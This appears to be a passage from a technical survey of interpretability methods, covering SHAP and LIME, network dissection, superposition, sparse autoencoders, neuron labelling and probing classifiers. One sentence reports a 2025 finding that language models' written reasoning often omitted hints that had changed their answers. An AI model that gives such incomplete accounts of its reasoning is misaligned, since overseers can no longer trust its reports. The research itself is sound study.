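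Suppose a model uses only income, and rent in the data always rises and falls with income. The average output is 20, and one applicant's output is 80. The marginal version of SHAP fills in absent features from randomly chosen people. Knowing only the applicant's rent then doesn't change the expected output, so income gets all 60 points of credit and rent gets 0. The conditional version fills in absent features only from people who match the applicant on the features that are present. Knowing the rent now reveals the income, so each feature gets 30.

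The conditional version can reveal that a model relies on a protected characteristic through a correlated feature, but it can also assign importance to a feature the model never uses. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that did not take body mass index as an input, yet conditional values gave the index high importance. The marginal version shows which features the model uses, but it queries the model on combinations that may never occur, such as a heavy person with a very low body mass index. Conditional values are also hard to estimate because few people in a dataset match on many features at once.

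Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but suggested assuming that features are independent, which leads to marginal values. TreeSHAP supports both, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that its two settings disagree whenever features are correlated. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi concluded that the variety of versions was "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". Chen and colleagues, who included Lundberg and Lee, replied that the same choice arises with other explanation methods and with the coefficients of linear models when features are correlated. This defends SHAP against the charge of being worse than its rivals, but the axioms still guarantee a unique answer only after someone has decided how to treat absent features.

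Correlated features also cause a problem during training. If two features carry almost the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run a model that relies on the second. A feature ranking that is faithful to each model will then change from run to run. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning one is close to a linear function of others. The paper describes this as a limit of explaining single models rather than a criticism of SHAP.

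### Unstable explanations

LIME samples its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same prediction can produce different explanations. *S-LIME* (2021) reports a test on breast cancer data in which LIME explained one prediction of a 500-tree random forest 100 times, choosing five features each time. It selected only three features consistently, and their order varied. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two measures of how much repeated explanations differ and tries them on credit risk data. Users can detect this problem by running LIME again, and taking more samples should reduce it.

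Explanations can also differ between inputs that are almost the same. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), explanations from LIME and SHAP were stable for a linear classifier on artificial data but varied widely between neighbouring points for a small neural network. As with gradient maps, some of this variation may be correct. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves that exact SHAP values are stable where the model's output changes slowly. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a similar result for a variant of LIME, whose explanations become less stable as the model gets steeper or the samples get closer to the input.

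Stability and accuracy are different properties of an explanation method. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three methods on logistic regression and naive Bayes, two simple kinds of model for which the correct attributions are known. LIME appeared to be the least stable of the three but the most accurate.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They minded when methods disagreed about which features were most important, in what order, or whether a feature counted for or against the outcome, but not when the numbers differed, which 24 of them considered incomparable between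 methods. One interviewee described a refused loan where one method counted bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against.

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on news articles, photographs and two tables of data. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk of reoffending, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than 10 per cent of each method's 11 highest-scoring words at the same rank. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over image patches, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 over single pixels.

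Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure different things. In a linear model, for example, a feature with a weight of 2, a value of 3 and an average of 1 has a gradient of 2 and a SHAP value of 4. A feature with a weight of 3 that equals its average has a gradient of 3 and a SHAP value of 0, so gradients and SHAP rank the two features in opposite orders.

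However, users often had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed such explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners and asked how they resolved conflicts in their own work. In 86 per cent of the answers, people relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare users the choice, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

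### What SHAP cannot say about nearby changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and integrated gradients may do no better than guessing at answering questions about a model's behaviour near one input. For example, an applicant may want to know whether a higher income would improve their credit score, or a developer whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

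The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with a different, piecewise linear shape further away. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

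A model with one feature shows why. If the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness fixes the attribution at $f(1) - f(0)$. Two models might both output 0 at the baseline and 5 at the input, but one is still rising at the input, while the other has peaked at 8 and is falling. Both get an attribution of 5, but increasing the feature a little raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. With more features, too, one can keep the model fixed near the input and change it elsewhere to give the attribution any desired value.

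A user who has only the attribution must therefore guess. Bilodeau and colleagues state this as

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour when it is there, and specificity the guaranteed chance of not reporting it when it isn't. A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both. For example, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria for cancer trials had no effect on survival. According to the theorem, the values alone do not justify this conclusion.

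These guarantees concern the worst case, and attributions might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, then tested whether attributions could predict the direction of the output's change and identify features to which the output was especially sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, probably because they describe behaviour near the input, but they were no better than guessing on images.

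They recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. For example, to find out whether more income would help, one can raise the income in the input and run the model again. For a model whose output changes by at most 1 when the feature changes by 1, their formula implies that five random queries have a 92 per cent chance of detecting an effect of at least 0.01 within a range of 0.05. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 queries give a more than 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

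SHAP's defenders can reply that SHAP values were never predictions about small changes. In the one-feature example, 5 is the correct difference from the baseline for both models. This is a good reply to the claim that the values are wrong, but it also means that many users have misread them.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) raises another objection, giving examples in which the only feature that is enough to settle a prediction gets a SHAP value of 0 while irrelevant features get nonzero values. Suppose that a model has two features, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 whenever the first is 1, 0 for the pair (0, 1) and 4 for (0, 0). For the input (1, 1), the first feature guarantees the output of 1 on its own. If all four pairs are equally likely in the baseline, fixing the first feature before the second lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1, and fixing it after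 the second raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. The two effects cancel, so the first feature gets a SHAP value of 0, while the second gets −0.5.

All these failures can happen by accident, but *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone could deliberately make a biased model look fair in both tools' explanations.

### Use in companies and the law

Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed organizations and reported in 2020 that the main users of deployed explanations were engineers debugging their own models, rather than the people the models affected. The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed also used explanations to justify model behaviour to customers and managers. Software makers have built LIME and SHAP into their products. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a cloud service released in 2020, uses a version of KernelSHAP, and the *TrustyAI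 Explainability Toolkit* (2021) includes a version of LIME designed to be more stable. Chaszczewicz noted in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) that people still considered using explanations in healthcare despite their many published limitations.

Credit is a natural use for SHAP because lenders have a legal duty to give reasons. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected applicants to the specific principal reasons for the decision. When a lender uses a scoring system, the official commentary allows several ways to choose these reasons, including comparing the applicant on each factor with the average of all applicants or of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. These averages act as two different SHAP baselines and can produce different reasons for the same refusal. SHAP is better suited to giving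 these reasons than to advising applicants on what to change, because the notice explains a past decision.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, contribute to a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not prescribe LIME, SHAP or any other method.

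### Language models

Researchers at AI laboratories make little use of LIME and SHAP to study the internals of language models. Both tools work only with inputs and outputs, so they can show that a word in the prompt affected the answer, but not which attention heads or MLP layers used it. They also take a lot of compute. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has $2^{1000}$ subsets, and each sampled subset requires another run of the model, often on garbled text unlike anything it normally processes. Activation patching also measures the effect of a replacement, but it replaces activations inside the model instead of parts of the input.

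Changing the prompt is still useful for checking a model's written account of its own reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and found that when a hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning often left out the hint.

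## Network dissection and the labelling of units

Network dissection and its successors label the units inside a network, which LIME and SHAP do not. They grew out of an unexpected finding at MIT. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network with AlexNet's design to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The training data had no labels for objects, yet many units came to respond to particular objects.

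Zhou and colleagues labelled each unit by collecting the 60 photographs that activated it most and showing crowd workers only the regions that caused the activation. The workers named the common theme and marked the pictures that did not fit. About 60 per cent of the units in each layer had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their pictures. In the last convolutional layer, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, while 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the best clue to a scene (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54).

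### Scoring units against labelled images

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the crowd workers with a labelled image set called Broden. It merges several older collections and covers more than 1,000 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. Network dissection works as follows:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
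2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions.
3. Enlarge the unit's grid to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels $M$ with the pixels $L_c$ of each concept $c$, over the whole image set.
5. Give the unit the label of the best-scoring concept, provided the score is above 0.04.

The score is called intersection over union:

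$$IoU_c = \frac{\sum |M \cap L_c|}{\sum |M \cup L_c|}$$

Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, a concept covers 150, and they overlap on 30. The union is 100 + 150 − 30 = 220 pixels, so the score is 30/220 = 0.14. The unit easily passes as a detector for the concept, although 70 per cent of its active pixels lie outside the concept and it misses 80 per cent of the concept. An overlap of 10 pixels would also have passed, with a score of 10/240 = 0.042.

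The cutoff has to be low partly because step 2 fixes the size of the active area. If a concept covers 5 per cent of all pixels, a unit that is active on 0.5 per cent cannot score much above 0.1, even if it is active only on that concept. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

"Network Dissection" also reports a test in which people judged the labels, using only units for which raters had agreed with an earlier human description. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 82 per cent of the human labels but only 37 per cent of the automatic ones, because Broden has few words for simple patterns. A unit that detects something missing from Broden gets a poor label or none.

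### Single units and random directions

A layer's activations can be treated as coordinates, with one axis per unit. Rotating the axes produces new units that are mixtures of the old ones. If one unit detects dogs and another lamps, a rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with a unit for dogs plus lamps and one for dogs minus lamps. If the next layer undoes the rotation, the network's outputs don't change. An earlier paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported that such mixtures looked as meaningful as single units, in which case labelling units would be pointless.

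Bau and colleagues compared single units with random directions, using the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. When they applied a random rotation to the layer's representation, the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. In this network, single units match human concepts much better than random directions do. But the researchers did not search for the best directions, and some combinations of units might match concepts better than any single unit.

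The rotated network classifies exactly as well as the original, so a network can lose interpretability without losing accuracy. Batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales activations, also greatly reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent.

### Removing units and forcing them on

A unit's overlap with a concept is only a correlation. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues therefore set units to zero in a VGG-16 network trained on 365 kinds of scene. For each scene, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy fell when they removed each one alone. The four most important units for ski resorts had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

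| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Naming the scene, all classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing just the top four units lowered ski resort accuracy to 64.0 per cent. Across all 365 scenes, removing a scene's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that scene to 53.0 per cent on average. Ari Morcos and colleagues had earlier found that removing units selective for one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing others, and *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) re-examined the question. The figures in the table help clarify this dispute, because they show that removing units can sharply reduce accuracy on one class while hardly changing the average over hundreds. But Bau and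 colleagues chose the units by the damage their removal caused, so the experiment shows that a few units matter for each scene and supports the units' labels only indirectly.

Image generators allow a more direct test because the labelled object is in the output. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random numbers into realistic pictures. They measured the effect of a set of units $U$ on a concept $c$ as

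$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

where $s_c$ marks the pixels that show the concept, and $x_{\text{on}}$ and $x_{\text{off}}$ are the pictures with the units forced to a high value and to zero. In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 units per object removed most people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared. In a generator of churches, forcing 20 door units on added doors to buildings, in a style that suited each building, but almost never to the sky or a tree. Later layers can evidently override a unit, so its effect depends on the rest of the picture.

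Dissection also helped improve generated pictures. In about ten minutes, a person could pick out 20 of 512 units whose most activating pictures contained visible flaws. With these units off, people preferred the new pictures to the originals 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 49.9 per cent when 20 random units were off.

### Detectors that miss most of their objects

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, objected to the word "detector". In AlexNet, 59 of the 60 photographs that most activated one unit showed monarch butterflies, which made it a butterfly detector by the standard of Zhou and colleagues. But 72 of the 1,241 butterfly photographs in the set did not activate the unit at all. A lower activation threshold would include more of the butterfly photographs, but at the threshold that best balanced missed butterflies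 against false alarms, over 99 per cent of the photographs above it showed something else. Gale and colleagues found similar problems in the three units with the highest dissection scores for buses.

Bau and colleagues (2020) appear to disagree with Gale and colleagues. They report that a unit labelled "airplane" could tell airplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6 per cent accuracy, giving equal weight to airplanes and everything else. But only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the unit is equally accurate on both groups, then among 100,000 photographs it would be active on about 171 of the 200 airplanes and about 14,400 other pictures. The two papers' figures can therefore both be correct. The unit carries a lot of information about airplanes, but its activity alone is poor evidence that a picture contains one. Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a unit must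 be to count as a detector is partly a matter of terminology.

### Units with several meanings

A single label cannot cover everything a polysemantic unit responds to. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) let labels combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not". Their program starts from single concepts, adds one concept at a time, and keeps the ten formulas with the highest overlap at each step. For one unit, dissection's label "bullring" had an overlap score of 0.05, while a ten-concept formula that included baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields scored 0.17.

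On average, the score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Some increase was inevitable, since a longer formula has more ways to fit. Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand and judged 31 per cent polysemantic. The others had a coherent meaning, though Broden sometimes had no label for it. For example, a unit with the formula "cradle or bus or fire escape" detected vertical rails.

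"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" (2020) explained neurons in an image classifier and in a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. Some neurons in the sentence model followed crude rules, such as activating when the first sentence mentioned a man and the second did not. The image classifier was more accurate when its easily explained neurons were active, but the sentence model was less accurate, so a clear label may reveal that a neuron has learned a shortcut.

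In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) pointed out that earlier formulas describe only a unit's highest activations, and found separate formulas for several activation ranges. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaced the step-by-step search for formulas, which can miss the best one.

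*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that the choice of data can also mislead. The paper examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated the neuron asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the top sentences described events on particular dates. In novels, they described people taking objects out of bags and pockets.

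Bolukbasi and colleagues asked annotators to look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set was random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of random sets. Across the four text collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. The researchers explain that BERT places similar sentences close together and that each collection occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other even if the direction has no general meaning. They recommend testing every label on several datasets.

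### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) examines a possible cause of polysemantic units. It defines a feature, roughly, as a property of the input that a large enough network would give its own neuron. A network may store more features than it has dimensions by assigning them directions that are almost at right angles to each other. An $n$-dimensional space has at most $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$.

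A small network trained to store five features in two dimensions kept only the two most important ones when the features were often active. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the measurement is 0.31 along the directions of its two neighbours and −0.81 along the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each measurement and replacing negative values with zero leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with a value of 1, feature 2, which lies between them, measures 0.62, while features 1 and 3 measure only 0.19 each. The same procedure then leaves only feature 2, which is absent from the input. Superposition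 therefore works well only if features rarely occur together.

The theory may also explain why network dissection and the BERT study got opposite results about random directions. Each convolutional unit passes through its own activation function, which encourages features to align with individual units. A transformer's residual stream has no such preferred axes, and Bolukbasi and colleagues took their neurons from BERT's equivalent of that stream.

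Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic units do not prove it. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical result showing that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are more neurons than features.

### Sparse autoencoders

One response to superposition is to train networks that avoid it. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), one such attempt changed the activation function, which produced more neurons with a single meaning but made others harder to interpret. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave the network unchanged and change which directions people label. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied SAEs to language models in 2023, as did a team at Anthropic led by Trenton Bricken.

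An SAE is a small extra network that takes a layer's activations $x$, turns them into a much longer list of feature values $f$, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$f = \max(0,\, W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

In the standard version, training makes the following sum as small as possible over many inputs:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes active features, so that only a few are active for each input. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the layer, and $f_i$ measures how much of that direction is present. In the pentagon example, both units are active in the activation (0.31, 0.95), which gives neither unit a label. An ideal SAE with five features would turn this activation into (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), which identifies feature 2.

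SAEs do not reconstruct activations perfectly, so their features leave part of the computation undescribed. The researcher also has to choose the number of features and the penalty $\lambda$, and different choices give different features. Barez and colleagues still conclude that many features are much closer to having a single meaning than neurons are, and that some affect the model's behaviour.

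### From word lists to written labels

SAEs made labelling a larger task. *DECODE* (2026) gives their typical size as 16,384 to 262,144 features, too many for people to inspect. Network dissection could not label them instead because, according to *CoSy* (2024), both it and its compositional successor need images with labelled regions and mainly suit convolutional units.

MILAN, which Evan Hernandez and colleagues at MIT published in 2022, writes a free description of the image regions that activate a unit. It looks for a description $d$ that is likely for those regions $E$ but not likely in general, by maximizing

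$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The second term penalizes descriptions such as "objects", which fit almost any unit. CLIP-Dissect, by Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng at the University of California San Diego, appeared the same year. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to score how well each picture matches each word in a list. It then picks the word whose scores best follow the unit's activations, so nobody has to label pixels.

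In May 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI extended automatic labelling to text. They gave GPT-4 passages marked with one neuron's activations and asked it to explain what activated the neuron. A model that received only the explanation then predicted the neuron's activation on every token of other passages, and they scored the explanation by how closely the predictions matched the real activations. They did this for all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. Most explanations scored poorly, but just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

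MAIA, from MIT in 2024, added experiments. A language model proposes what a unit in a vision model detects, generates or edits images to test the idea, and revises it. The same year, the non-profit lab Transluce trained smaller open models to write and score descriptions, then used them to label the neurons of an eight-billion-parameter Meta Llama model. Later explainers mostly describe SAE features. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), for example, first uses a language model to reject vague labels, such as "things" or "important words", and features with mixed meanings.

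### How good the labels are

Researchers now commonly score a neuron's description by having a model use it to classify whole passages instead of predicting every activation. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini describes a neuron from the passages that activate it most, then uses only that description to sort 20 new passages, ten that activate the neuron and ten that do not. Guessing would score 0.5. In a transformer built so that few neurons are active at once, 100 random neurons scored 0.866 on average. The paper reports this as a 43 per cent improvement on a comparable ordinary transformer, which implies a score of about 0.61 for the ordinary one.

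A poor label can still score highly on such a test, for the same reason as with the airplane unit. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and its label leads to the right answer for 90 per cent of the passages that activate it and 90 per cent of those that don't. In 10,000 ordinary passages, the label would pick out nine of the ten that activate the feature, but also 999 that don't.

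The choice of inactive passages also affects whether a test catches a bad label. If a feature responds to baseball but is labelled "sport", a passage about football will expose the mistake, while random passages rarely will. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore includes passages that activate a similar feature but not the one under test. It also draws active examples from the whole range of activation instead of only the top, and has two language models test each other's labels. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about another weakness, shortcuts in the test data that could give a label a good score regardless of its content.

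Tests of labels with human readers are rarer. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read labels for SAE features and judged whether passages would activate those features. Their combined judgements were right for 27 of 30 passages. The researchers had drawn the 30 features from the 60 with the best automatic scores, so the result may not hold for typical labels.

All these scores measure whether a label predicts when a feature is active, not whether the feature does what the label suggests. In 2023, Jing Huang, Christopher Potts and colleagues at Stanford tested OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons on both counts. Even the highest-scoring explanations were often wrong about when a neuron was active, and interventions gave little or no evidence that the neurons played the role described. *DECODE* notes that some newer methods base the label on a feature's effect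 on the model's output instead of on the text that activates the feature.

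## Probing classifiers

Network dissection starts with a unit and looks for a concept that fits it. A probe starts with a property the researcher has chosen and looks for it in all of a layer's units at once, so it can find information that no single unit carries. To build a probe that recognizes parts of speech, a researcher would:

1. Freeze the language model, so that its weights cannot adapt to the new task.
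2. Run sentences with known parts of speech through the model and record each word's activation in one layer.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the part of speech from this activation alone.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on sentences that were not in its training data.

A linear probe computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, and $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights and constants, with one row for each label. If there are only two labels, such as "noun" and "other", only the difference between the two rows matters, and this difference is a direction in the layer. Suppose it is (1.5, −1) and the constants differ by −0.5. A word with the activation (2, 1) then scores 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the softmax turns into an 82 per cent probability of being a noun.

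### The first probes

In *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* (2016), Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik tested whether a sentence's vector records who did what to whom. They generated active and passive sentences containing the word "school" and trained a classifier to tell whether the school performed the action or received it. With vectors from Skip-Thought, a network that reads a sentence's words in order, the classifier was right 91 per cent of the time. With averages of word vectors, it did no better than guessing, although a classifier could tell perfectly from the same averages whether the sentence contained "school". In the same year, Xing Shi and colleagues probed a translation network for the grammar of the sentences it was translating.

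Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, probed for simpler properties, such as which of two words came first. Vectors from a recurrent network gave 91 per cent accuracy. Averaged word vectors gave 70 per cent, well above the 50 per cent for guessing, even though averaging discards word order. This is probably because some English words tend to come before others, so the classifier could often guess the order from the words alone. The averages also predicted sentence length with 45 to 65 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for always choosing the most common length. Replacing every word with a random one hardly changed this accuracy. Adi and colleagues traced it to a statistical effect in which averaging more vectors tends to produce a shorter vector.

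Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to image classifiers. They trained a separate linear probe on each layer to predict the same classes as the network, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99 per cent on the raw pixels to 31 per cent after the last block, and almost every block lowered it. But a layer can make a property easier to read without having learned anything. In a digit classifier that had not yet been trained, the error fell from 8 to 2 per cent as the images passed through layers of random weights.

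### Concept vectors

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues at Google used linear probes to explain a classifier's decisions. To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", a user collects pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The direction $v$ at right angles to the boundary is the concept activation vector. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) then calculates how the zebra logit $S$ would respond to a tiny step in this direction:

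$$\nabla_h S(h) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this number is positive. If stripes raise the logit on 80 of 100 photographs, the score is 0.8. A direction that separates two sets of random pictures can score highly by chance, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with many random sets and rejected concepts whose scores did not differ significantly from the random ones. Unlike an ordinary probe, TCAV checks whether the output responds to the direction. However, it tests only tiny changes, and the score does not measure how large the response is.

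### Reading a parse tree from distances

A probe can also test for a structure instead of a label. A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically. Hewitt's essay *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food." The word "store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links away from it in the tree. "Chef" is one link away, because the chef, not the store, was out of food.

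Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between activations match distances in the tree. Their probe is a single matrix $B$, which defines a squared distance between words $i$ and $j$:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{T}\big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

They trained $B$ on sentences with hand-made trees to minimize

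$$\sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \big|\, d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \,\big|$$

where $d_T$ is the number of links between two words and $|s|$ is the length of sentence $s$. Squared distances worked better in practice, and they also suit trees. If every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, two words that are two links apart have a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2, by Pythagoras' theorem.

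The program reads off a tree by joining the words of a new sentence with the shortest possible set of connections. It got 82.5 per cent of the links right using the best layer of BERT-large, and 77.0 per cent using the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. Linking each word to the next gets 48.9 per cent right. The strongest baseline, ELMo's word embeddings passed through a recurrent layer with random weights, reached 59.8 per cent. A second probe matched the length of a vector to a word's depth in the tree. It found the root of the sentence 90.1 per cent of the time with BERT-large and 64.4 per cent with the strongest baseline.

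The random layer had as many dimensions as ELMo's trained layer, so the probe could not have learned to parse from just any informative vectors. Mapping the 1,024 dimensions to 64 or 128 gave results as good as using them all, so the trees needed only a small number of dimensions. Hewitt and Manning acknowledged that a deep network probe would almost certainly parse better, but they were testing the stricter claim that the distances themselves encode the tree.

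### Control tasks

A part-of-speech probe may be accurate because the model has worked out each word's role in its sentence. Or the activation may simply reveal which word it belongs to, and the probe may have memorized that "chef" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "chef" might count as an adverb wherever it occurs. The tag has to stay fixed because no probe could predict freshly drawn random tags on new text. They then trained the same kind of probe on these tags and defined

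$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe with 97 per cent on the real task and 90 per cent on random tags has a selectivity of 7 points. One with 95 and 70 per cent has a selectivity of 25, so its slightly lower accuracy is better evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found differences of this size on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
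|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scored 0.1 points higher than the other on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and is the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help. The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The large one often tagged the middle word of names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural, perhaps because it combined signs of a plural with signs of a name in a way that the language model does not.

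Some properties may still require a larger probe. A probe with one hidden layer identified the word each word depends on with 92.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.0 per cent for a simpler bilinear probe. But the larger probe was even more accurate on the control task, at 93.0 per cent.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe reached 96.6 per cent accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on an untrained layer, so accuracy alone showed almost no benefit from training. But selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and only 20.6 on the untrained one, so the probe on the untrained layer probably relied more on recognizing words.

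Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, since the same linear probe scored 75.7 per cent on the random tags with the untrained layer and 65.2 per cent with ELMo's second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model through prompts. The method scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, only 19.8 points less than on real ones. This would have made it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore disputes that control accuracy can be credited to the probe alone. Selectivity is still in use, and Barez and colleagues treat accuracy on the control task as the baseline for a probe and take low selectivity to mean that the probe may have exploited spurious features.

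### Information and effort

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. If probing is meant to measure how much information the activations $R$ contain about a property $T$, the quantity of interest is the mutual information

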